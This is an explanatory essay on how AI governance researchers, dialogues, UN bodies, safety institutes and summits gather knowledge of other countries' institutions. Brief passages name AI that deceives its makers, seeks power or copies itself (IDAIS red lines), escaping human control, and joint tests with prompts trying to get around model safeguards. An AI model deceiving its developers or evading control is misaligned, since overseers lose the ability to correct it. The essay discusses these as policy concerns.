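A good rule is to use an index or a language model only when you would notice a wrong answer, and otherwise to ask a local reader.

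By this rule, language models are good for finding documents, suggesting search terms in other languages, producing a first translation, and listing every passage in a long law that mentions penalties. The researcher can check these results against the original text. She can also ask a model to compare two drafts, as long as she checks the changes it reports and remembers that it may have missed others. She shouldn't take a statistic from a model's memory, even for a rich and well-documented country.

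Indices work well for choosing which countries to study and for finding evidence that others have already collected. The individual entries are more useful than the totals. Nigeria is 70th in the Oxford ranking, but a researcher can learn much more from its scores of 80.5 for policy capacity and 39.1 for infrastructure. When two indices give very different results for a country, as they do for Kyrgyzstan, that is a good reason to look at it more closely.

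Researchers need a local reader to learn what officials enforce, whether companies treat guidance as an order, which ministry can block a bill, and whether an institute has any staff. Often nobody has written the answers down, so better software won't find them. Local readers are also the best people to ask whether a search has missed something important, because a foreigner can't notice that a law is missing from the results if she has never heard of it.

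Local experts have little time, so it makes sense to let software do the first pass. A researcher could then send a Kenyan lawyer the ten passages where two translations disagree, rather than a 200-page translation to approve. The researcher could also send her a list of the laws found so far and ask what is missing.

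## Which collaborations between researchers bring in local knowledge?

A Kenyan lawyer who checks ten doubtful passages can save a foreign team from embarrassing mistakes, but by then the team has already chosen what to study. If she had joined at the start, she might have told them they were reading the wrong law.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who worked in Cambridge and Beijing, recommended in 2020 that academics work together from that earlier stage. They wanted research agendas that require people from several cultures, translations of key papers, conferences that move between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and postdocs. They suggested a comparative foresight exercise in which researchers in different countries would study what people there hope for and fear from AI.

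### What came of the 2020 recommendations

ÓhÉigeartaigh and one of his co-authors, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, did some of this themselves. Their paper was also published in Chinese, and the two launched a series of translations, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

The International Conference on Learning Representations was due to meet in Ethiopia in 2020, which would have made it the first of the leading machine-learning conferences held in Africa, but it moved online because of the pandemic. It met in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023. A smaller conference on AI ethics, which the paper had singled out for staying in the United States, has since met in Oxford, Montreal and Madrid, but not outside North America and Europe.

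ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng also co-chaired a series of workshops, the third on 9 December 2022. Its page, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop*, lists a country after each speaker's name, and one panel question was about priorities for AI governance in different countries. The speaker for Brazil was its deputy consul general in San Francisco, the speaker for Malaysia worked for UNESCO in Beijing, and the speaker for South Africa was a fellow at a Dutch university who had qualified as a lawyer in England, Wales and Zimbabwe.

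These people may well know the countries in question. The Brazilian, for example, had helped negotiate UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. But a listener could easily mistake one diplomat's opinion for Brazil's. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues guarded against this in 2020 by writing that the members of their first workshop didn't represent the diversity of views in their regions. Organisers could go further by inviting two people from the same country who disagree with each other, and by stating each speaker's job when introducing them.

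The two organisers' web pages list the speakers and link to recordings, but don't show whether anyone changed a research question or withdrew a claim afterwards.

### Co-authored studies

Participants in the first workshop, in July 2019, supplied one correction that was published: a softer translation of China's 2030 goal, as becoming "a primary" centre of AI innovation.

The Chinese wording is ambiguous and this reading suits Beijing, so a second Chinese reader with no stake in the matter would have been useful. Local co-authors are also best at catching errors about their own country. Nobody on the team noticed that the words they attributed to Andrew Ng were a reporter's.

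Local partners can't correct a research question that a foreign team settled before they joined. Kenya's team had this problem in the AI safety institutes' joint tests, which other countries led. Such arrangements are often understandable, because the foreign team won its grant by promising a particular study, and few funders will pay for months of discussion about what to study.

The Global Code of Conduct for Equitable Research Partnerships, a 2018 code for research in general, asks teams to include local researchers throughout, from the design of a study to its authorship. Authorship alone is a poor sign that a team did this, because a name can be added to a finished paper. Better signs are who controlled the budget and whether the local partner ever changed the plan. A small planning grant, paid to the local partner before the main proposal, would help them take part in the design.

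### Exchanges and the loss of talent

A visiting researcher can learn things that papers leave out, such as which officials respond to calls. In 2020, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues knew of no exchange programme explicitly focused on AI and only one international fellowship on AI ethics and governance, at the Berggruen Institute's China centre. General schemes already existed, such as Schwarzman Scholars, whose participants study in Beijing.

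A danger of research visits is that the visitors stay. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI talent moves abroad. They wrote their chapter on the "Global Majority" from the United States, where Raji, a Nigerian lawyer, is a doctoral student.

Joint posts reduce this danger. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program in Nairobi while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge (LawAI, *Cecil Abungu*). Gathoni Ireri, an ILINA scholar, also works as a research assistant at the University of Cape Town (Tech Policy Press, *Gathoni Ireri*). Her second job is in another African country rather than in one of the hubs.

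### Regional centres: who sets the questions?

ILINA runs a seminar followed by a paid research fellowship. In 2024 it offered fellows $3,500 for about three months of part-time work on catastrophic risks or animal welfare. According to *Junior Research Fellowship*, an online listing whose text is marked as AI-generated, the 2026 scholarship was $5,000 and the programme was mostly remote.

The ILINA Program's calls for applicants show how its research questions changed. The first item in the *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* was a list of research ideas by Markus Anderljung, who works at GovAI in Britain. Another was how to get governments in the Global South "to be more concerned" about existential risk. The premise is that these governments are wrong, and the fellow's task is to find out how to persuade them.

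The ILINA Program's 2026 call, *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, starts with African policymaking instead. It invites projects that use primary data on how AI affects African countries, or that study how geopolitics limits what African governments can do. Its questions include what a country borrowing from European AI law should change to suit its own capacity and goals, and which dangers are specific to the Global South. A fellow's answers could include findings that people in Oxford would not expect.

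The change is real, but it may not be the result of collaboration, since nobody has published an explanation for it. It is also partial. Only three of the seven areas concern Africa or the Global South, and the other four, such as AI agents and whistleblowing, could appear in a call from London. Even the area on African policy takes "AI safety objectives" as given. By contrast, at a roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action*, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, set speculative futures aside and asked what safety means for Africans.

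Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes a programme with the opposite arrangement, in which an African institution sets the agenda. Four researchers who have or are studying for a doctorate at a Southern African university spend three months developing the institution's framework for "just AI". The fellows have to work within that agenda, and three months is too short to follow a bill through parliament. Researchers concerned about loss of control may also find that the framework barely covers it.

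AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, works with government staff as well as researchers in Southeast Asia. Its 12-week fellowship started with the Philippines and Indonesia, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AISA Governance Academy*. Civil servants know how their ministry reaches a decision, but they may be reluctant to criticise it in front of foreigners and colleagues, so researchers may learn more by talking to them privately after a seminar than from the seminar itself.

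AI Safety Asia's work also shows that a regional study has to limit how much local knowledge it gathers from each country. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) covers 11 countries, from Singapore to Timor-Leste. Brookings, the Washington think tank that published the study with AI Safety Asia, says the recommendations came partly from six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society, too few for each country to have its own. Outsiders can also put the region in the wrong place. Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025), an entry on AI Safety Asia's scenario workshops for Southeast Asian leaders, lists the project under South Asia.

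The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales works in Spanish. In 2023 its researchers published proposals for Spain's trial of the EU's AI rules, and a study of how Argentina could feed people if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked sunlight. The Argentina study depends on local facts, such as the country's large food exports. But speaking Spanish doesn't make someone from Madrid an expert on Mexico's ministries, so researchers who want a partner for a particular country can ask where the observatory's current staff have worked.

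### The same few donors

Several of these programmes depend on American and British money. ILINA asked for donations on Manifund, an American website, to pay fellows $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere. One donor writes on the request, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, that he gave because he knows Abungu's work. A Berkeley organisation, BERI, handles the money.

Several partners ran a fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems and people can work together. AI Safety South Africa led the project, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, helped fund it and oversaw the research, according to the foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed money, much of which comes from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and CSER.

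Donors can influence what researchers study without giving them instructions. If applicants know that five people in California and London decide most grants, they will propose what those people already find interesting. The people who run the programmes can fairly reply that hardly anyone else funds this work in Africa, and that without the money there would be no local researchers who could disagree with the donors.

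Holding the fellowship in Africa also has advantages. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at around $20,500 per fellow, 46 percent of it for stipends, and says the programme can take researchers who face restrictive visa rules. The programme also aims to shape an African research agenda.

A research centre with several donors is still exposed to each donor's interests. The Global Center on AI Governance in Cape Town has done funded work for the Gates Foundation, the Atlantic Council and Meta, which supported a study of AI in Africa. A centre with several unrelated donors can at least displease one without losing all its funding. Longer grants that let the centre choose its own topics would also help.

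### What the programmes measure

No independent evaluation of ILINA seems to exist. In its 2024 announcement, the ILINA Program says that alumni went on to GovAI's fellowship and similar programmes. The hubs would consider these careers successful, but that doesn't show whether people in Oxford learned anything about Kenya.

The Cape Town fellowship's announcement quotes one of the people behind the fellowship on its "phenomenal outcomes". The University of Cape Town (UCT) AI Initiative, which took part, lists more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries and "tangible influence" on policy in two unnamed African countries. It is unclear from the list whether these are targets or results.

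Condor Camp, a training course whose participants founded AI safety groups at two South African universities, surveyed people before and after the course. The results on Manifund must cover 25 participants, since 15 of them made up 60 percent. The number who saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering the field fell from 15 to 8. The numbers worried about contacts and career paths fell less, from 11 to 9 and from 11 to 8. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how much would have changed without the course, and people often feel more confident just after a course. The survey measured how ready participants felt to join the field, so it doesn't show what the field learned from them.

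It would take little effort to measure how much local partners change a project. The project could write down its research question and main claims before the partners join, then publish a list of what the partners changed.

### Track-two dialogues

The best-known unofficial talks on extreme risks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), started by the scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. The Safe AI Forum, which organises the talks, began inside the research group FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

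| Date | Place | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| March 2024 | Beijing | Ban AI that can copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
| September 2024 | Venice | Treat AI safety as a global public good, with agreements for emergencies and research on verification |
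| July 2025 | Shanghai | Require safety evaluations, and set red lines that outsiders can verify |
| April 2026 | London | States should act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield as signatories of all four statements from 2023 to 2025, along with two of the organisers. Repeated meetings let people say things they wouldn't say to a stranger. But no signatory of those four statements lists an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so the dialogues mainly connect China with North America and Europe.

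Some participants know a lot about how Chinese policy works. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who signed in Shanghai, work at an institute under China's industry ministry. They also hold posts in the AI Industry Alliance, which collected Chinese companies' voluntary safety commitments, so they could tell a foreign colleague why the companies accepted some commitments and not others. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) also lists Hu as a participant, so foreign researchers may be hearing from the same few people at different events.

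Little of this knowledge reaches the published statements. The London statement names no Chinese or American agency or law. In Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. Officials are usually polite to visiting Turing Award winners, so their reaction is weak evidence of what they intended to do.

Researchers may learn more from conversation. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan correctly predicted in an article that China would soften its consent rule for chatbot data. Singer also convenes dialogues between American and Chinese experts, according to the author note in Singer and Munga (2026). He may have learned something useful from those dialogues, or he may just be good at interpreting Chinese policy.

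Even an agreed text can differ between languages. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in the original English and an official Chinese translation.

| Subject | English | Chinese, translated back |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Trillions of dollars and millions of lives | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |
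| Some damage from cyberattacks | Now likely | Now hard to avoid |
| "Non-state actors" | Include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities able and intending to misuse AI | Those acting without government authorisation |

The first difference looks like a mistake, though it makes the amount of money about ten times smaller and the number of deaths about ten times larger. The last difference could matter in a negotiation. A private company that hacks foreign targets for a ministry is a non-governmental entity, so the English definition seems to include it, but it has government authorisation, so the Chinese definition excludes it. American prosecutors charged employees of one such Chinese company, i-Soon, in 2025. The scientists may have agreed about terrorists without noticing that their two definitions covered different groups.

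Readers can also mistake these statements for official ones. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) lists the Venice text as "enacted" by a multinational initiative, though the text isn't binding. The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, but Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its own summit.

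*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that statements from track-two dialogues "have informed" official negotiations. That is plausible, but IDAIS dates its first dialogue to 31 October 2023, the day before the British summit opened, and diplomats had presumably drafted most of the summit's declaration by then. Showing influence would require a negotiator's account or a draft that changed after a meeting, and no independent evaluation of IDAIS appears to have looked for either.

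### Is this an epistemic community?

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are hopeful about such groups because of work by the political scientist Peter Haas. In 1992 he described an epistemic community as a network of people whom policymakers recognise as experts. The members share values, agree on what causes a problem, judge evidence by the same standards, and want the same kind of policy. Governments listen to these experts most when unsure what their own interests require.

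Haas applied the idea to the ozone layer. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. Scientists and officials in American agencies and the UN Environment Programme who accepted the theory helped bring about the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited production of the chemicals. AI resembles this case in that a few companies make most of the product. But scientists could measure ozone, whereas AI researchers have no agreed measure of how close a system is to escaping human control, and some think the danger is overstated. Manufacturers could also develop replacement chemicals, while AI companies have no obvious substitute for a frontier model.

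Arms control is politically closer to AI, because rival powers had to cooperate while keeping secrets and fearing they would fall behind. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite Emanuel Adler's work on how experts helped the Americans and Soviets reach a shared understanding of the problem. They present this as a success for "cross-cultural" communities, but Adler's title refers to "national epistemic communities". In his account, American strategists worked out the ideas first and won over their own government, and Soviet experts took them up later. The weapons were also easier to monitor than AI, since governments owned them and could count missile silos by satellite. Private companies own most frontier models, and anyone with the files can copy one.

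The comparison is also weak on local knowledge, because the ozone scientists had to understand the stratosphere but could succeed without knowing how Brazil's ministries worked. IDAIS might likewise persuade two governments that loss of control is possible even if its members still know little about most countries' institutions.

Scientists may not share their own governments' priorities. In consultations for an international session in 2026, only governments put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

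### What American and Chinese researchers can still do together

The two governments renewed their agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. American export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside a laboratory in California. Published research is generally exempt, so a joint paper on public test methods is much safer legally than joint work on an unreleased model.

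Meeting in a third country, as in Venice, avoids some visa problems but doesn't remove the worry that safety research can itself be dangerous. To test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, researchers need questions about how to make one, and neither country wants to give the other a good set of these questions. The London statement warns that defensive research on biology shouldn't advance offensive capabilities as a by-product. It also asks leading countries to build "domestic capacity" to test models for dangerous skills, rather than proposing joint tests.

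For less sensitive dangers, such as fraud, American and Chinese teams could write one public test in English and Chinese, run it on their own countries' models and exchange only the scores. They would have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer in each language, and they would probably learn more about each other's rules from arguing about that than from the scores.

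## Do international panels, networks and summits close the gap?

Governments have also set up official initiatives on AI. These involve far more countries than the unofficial dialogues, where scientists speak only for themselves. The main ones are a UN scientific panel, a UN dialogue for governments, the International AI Safety Report, a network of government testing teams, and a series of summits, including one in India in February 2026.

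International panels, networks and summits could supply representation (people from many countries taking part), shared evidence about what AI systems can do and how they fail, or knowledge of national institutions, such as which regulator can fine a company and whether it ever does. Representation does not necessarily bring knowledge of institutions. For example, a computer scientist from Peru could serve on a panel for three years without being asked to write about Peruvian ministries, and so publish nothing about them.

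### Who sits on the UN's scientific panel?

The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) for three years from 12 February 2026. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI and publish a report every year. They can't set rules or tell governments what to do.

The UN's open call for candidates in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each of the 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The ITU (the UN's telecommunications agency), UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies then reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres recommended the final 40 to the General Assembly.

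The criteria in the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* were expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes. Public policy and law counted as related fields, but candidates didn't have to show that they understood how their own government works. Governments could nominate people, but the UN only had to give those nominations "due consideration". No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. Two less obvious filters were that candidates had to apply in English and that the post is unpaid. A legal scholar in Dakar who works in French and has no employer to cover her time was probably less likely to apply than a professor at a rich English-speaking university.

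The panel is much less concentrated by nationality than research on catastrophic risk. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa. Three members, or 7.5 percent, come from the United States and the United Kingdom, which together produce around 60 percent of publications on catastrophic risk.

But the members' nationalities don't show where they work. The members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal, and Saint Kitts and Nevis all have posts at American universities. They may know their home countries well, but a researcher who wants to know what Senegal's data protection commission did last month would do better to ask someone in Dakar. And 156 UN member states, including Kenya, have no national on the panel.

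The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine's delegate objected to the Russian member, who he said had close links with Russian institutions and a management role at a state-owned bank. Such links are a good reason to doubt the member's independence and may keep him from writing frankly about Russian AI policy, but they may also help him understand it better than any outsider does.

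### What the panel found about unequal expertise

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after about three months of work that included one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable AI models or to take a meaningful part in governing them.

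The panel says this is because computing power, data and skilled evaluators are concentrated where companies build AI. In 2025, the United States hosted 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, China hosted 15 percent, and the rest of the world hosted 10 percent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Even governments with their own experts mostly receive only the test results that developers choose to share.

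The conclusion is plausible, but the panel doesn't list the countries or explain how it counted them. Its only source for the related claim that most governments in advanced economies lack the necessary technical staff is a 2024 article on barriers to global AI governance. A researcher therefore can't use the report to find out whether Chile or Poland could test a frontier model.

When the panel mentions a particular country, it is usually because someone tried an AI system there. For example, it reports that AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and it describes a trial of AI tutoring with nearly a thousand students in Türkiye. It also praises an assistant in a national health app that sorted patients with 93 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a foreign product, but it doesn't name the country. It mentions national institutions only in passing,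 as in a footnote on the Romanian court that annulled a presidential election.

The panel is much more useful on AI systems themselves. For example, it reports that in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, translation software has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Errors like these should worry anyone who relies on machine translation to study other countries.

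The panel admits that most evidence on AI's impacts comes from rich, English-speaking settings, and that there is little evidence on whether governance instruments work. It has counted more than 40 types of instrument and may publish a brief on how effective they are, which could help outsiders a good deal because it would have to cover what officials enforce. But the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, so its forty experts can't report how a Kenyan or Kyrgyz regulator behaves if nobody has studied it.

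The page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

### Should governments have more say?

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, examines the panel's design in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He says every scientific body that advises governments faces a dilemma. Governments are more likely to use its findings if it pays attention to their priorities and circumstances, but its scientists need to be free to report things that governments would rather not hear.

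The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments a large formal role. They help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Each cycle takes six or seven years, compared with about three for the equivalent body for biodiversity. The AI panel has to report every year, and governments have no right to approve what it writes.

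That independence was controversial. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger one in nominating experts, but richer countries opposed giving governments any means of influence. The resulting resolution was vague and didn't specify how the panel should set its rules of procedure. After the vote in February, the British delegate asked the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

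Government review lets officials correct mistakes about their own country, a practical advantage that Oweke doesn't discuss in these terms. A Brazilian official would notice if a draft described a Brazilian bill as a law. But the same official might also ask the authors to delete a paragraph about weak enforcement. In 2014, for example, governments removed from an IPCC summary figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. It might be better for the AI panel to let governments send public corrections, with evidence, and leave its members to decide what to change.

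Governments agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke doubts that it can be. Four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. They probably know more than most about frontier models, which is the expertise governments lack, so excluding them would have had drawbacks too.

### Does the UN's approach increase dependence on companies?

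The panel suggests ways to spread expertise, including national and regional safety institutes, temporary postings of technical staff to regulators, and investment in local computing power. It also says a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, may help.

McNeil (2026) objects in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that this approach would strengthen the companies whose power the panel warns about. A country can build data centres through its own firms and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, and OpenAI's models. The global fund could create the same dependence if large companies supply its computing power, models and training.

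McNeil is mainly concerned with who controls AI, but the objection also applies to expertise. Officials who learn to evaluate AI from a developer's course, using models the developer lends them, may not learn to look for problems the developer would prefer to hide.

Part of the criticism is unfair. McNeil faults the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control, but the panel's mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy. McNeil also overlooks the panel's discussion of downloadable models, which a government can run on its own computers, keeping sensitive data at home. The developer can't take these models back, but it also can't stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Governments put capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, and they may think depending on foreign companies is better than having no expertise. McNeil doesn't give an example of a country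 that built the expertise without those companies.

### What did the Geneva dialogue produce?

The panel's report was meant to give governments a common starting point for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The dialogue has no power to regulate. Its main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The recurring themes were too broad to commit anyone to anything. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, they included the divide between countries with and without AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation.

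Attendance was high. CADE, a civil-society project, reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The scientific panel cites a 2025 UN count in which 118 countries took no part in the major discussions on AI governance, so either figure is a large change. But the new figures measure attendance rather than engagement, since a delegation can listen to two days of speeches without influencing anything.

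Both UN bodies mainly carry information from AI experts to governments. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel, said in an interview published by allAfrica before the meeting that he wanted more governments to understand how AI might develop. But a researcher in Oxford who doesn't understand Indonesia's ministries needs information to go from governments to experts.

The preparations may be more useful to her than the meeting. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that organisations and individuals from every region sent more than 1,500 written submissions. She could use any public ones to find local groups to contact, though a submission will usually present its author's case rather than a neutral account of the country.

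The smaller meetings around the dialogue could help in the same way. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session that the organisation held in Geneva with a research centre at the National Law University in Delhi. Many of the participants came from outside Europe and North America. At a meeting like this, a lawyer who has just heard her government's official statement may be willing to explain informally what it left out.

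The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and its new co-chairs are now planning the consultations. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the scientific panel's work as a guide. They could also ask each delegation for a page naming the bodies that can inspect an AI developer, the law that gives them that power, and the last time they used it. Most governments could write this page in an afternoon, and it would also be useful to know which ones left it blank.

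### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel. Governments agreed to it in November 2023 at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain. An interim version followed in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition on 3 February 2026. It reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations.

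Bengio chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. They include a panel of advisers nominated by around 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The advisers comment on drafts but don't control the text. The United States nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition but, according to Bengio, declined to back the 2026 edition.

The report's writers are a much narrower group than its advisers. Most work at universities and research organisations in North America or Europe; one exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. A Kenyan or Indonesian adviser therefore joins after others have decided what to cover, as local reviewers on research projects do.

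The report gives examples of individual countries' rules rather than accounts of how their institutions behave. For instance, the 2026 edition mentions the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the second version of China's AI safety governance framework. It outlines roughly what both documents cover, but not which Chinese ministry resisted the framework or how many companies follow it.

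The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio co-chairs the panel and leads the safety report, and the panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 safety report at least seven times. Those citations include the safety report's claim that governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late, so the two documents amount to a single source for that claim.

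### The network of government testing teams

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Most people call it the network of AI safety institutes, and the UN panel was still using a version of the old name in July 2026.

The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the list was the same when the name changed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who criticise the institutes for neglecting systems already in use, give eleven. Another member may have joined since, or they may have counted the eleven signatories of the statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024 that launched the idea of a network. Those signatories included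 Germany and Italy but not Kenya.

They also wrongly credit the network with the International AI Safety Report, whose interim version came out six months before the network first met. The confusion is understandable, because the British institute belongs to the network and also provides the report's secretariat.

Each member government chooses its own team, and the teams learn mainly by testing models together. In an exercise published in June 2025, they tested two downloadable models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards, and compared a language model's verdicts on the answers with those of human readers. Both the safeguards and the language model's judging worked better in some languages than in others.

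The tests provide good shared evidence that would have been hard to produce without people who speak the languages. But most Telugu speakers live in India and most Farsi speakers live in Iran, and neither country was a member. Someone in Singapore or Sydney can check whether a model refuses a dangerous request in Telugu without knowing anything about India's electronics ministry. The tests also don't show whether any regulator acts when a model fails.

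The institutes' staff probably know a good deal about this. A tester in Seoul has to work with the ministry that funds her, so she can explain to a British colleague why it ignored a warning. Such conversations may be the network's most useful contribution to knowledge of other countries, but they remain private and leave out most of the world, including China and all of Latin America.

### What changed in New Delhi?

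India hosted the fourth AI summit in February 2026, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris. It was the first held in a developing country. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley declaration, while 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi declaration by the end of the summit. They included the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris.

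The agenda also broadened. The Bletchley summit was about the risks of frontier AI, while in New Delhi "safe and trusted AI" was the subject of one of seven working groups. The others covered topics such as jobs, science, social inclusion and access to computing power. A researcher who cares only about loss of control could reasonably call this a dilution, but a government that came to discuss farming and jobs might not have attended a summit about extinction.

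The list of signatories may be longer partly because the agenda was softer, since a government gives up little by endorsing a voluntary declaration that mentions its own priorities. It doesn't follow that the 88 governments and organisations would support anything stricter.

Some of the summit's effects were more concrete. Several AI companies voluntarily committed to publish aggregated data on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. Civil-society groups also used the summit to prepare proposals for the UN. The Global Network Initiative's session in Geneva built on submissions its partners had made during and after the meeting in India. Local organisations thus had two chances in six months to put their views to governments, though nobody appears to have traced any of their proposals into an official text.

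### Does anyone describe national institutions?

| Body | Who chooses the people | Where its information comes from | What it publishes about individual countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | The secretary-general proposes and the General Assembly appoints | Published research | Scattered examples, mostly of AI in use |
| Geneva dialogue | Governments choose their own delegates | Speeches and written submissions | Mainly a summary of themes |
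| International AI Safety Report | Governments nominate advisers; the chair leads the writers | Published research and reviewers' comments | Examples of rules |
| Testing network | Each member government | Joint tests of models | Test results by language |
| New Delhi summit | Governments choose delegates; the host runs the programme | Working groups and events | A joint declaration |

None of the five bodies regularly publishes an account of who holds power over AI in a given country and what they enforce, and none was designed to. A researcher who follows all five closely could therefore still make most of the mistakes that outsiders make about China, Kenya or Brazil.

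Other international organisations come closer to closing the gap. UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is for AI covers its laws, institutions, economy, education and infrastructure. Teams in the country gather the evidence and UNESCO publishes the results, including a report on Chile. The UN panel cites the method when it lists the kinds of capacity countries need. The OECD has reviewed AI policy in Germany and Egypt. These studies are a much better starting point than a declaration, but they depend on the government's cooperation, so the people who write them have a reason to soften criticism of weak enforcement.

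The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, shows how a tougher review can work. Assessors from other countries read the laws, visit the country, and interview officials and banks. They rate separately whether the required rules exist and whether they work, and the task force publishes both ratings. AI policy has no equivalent, partly because governments haven't agreed on a standard to measure one another against. Governments also have a strong reason to cooperate with the task force, since a place on its list of poor performers can make foreign banks reluctant to do business in their country, but they lose very little by refusing to explain what their AI regulators do.
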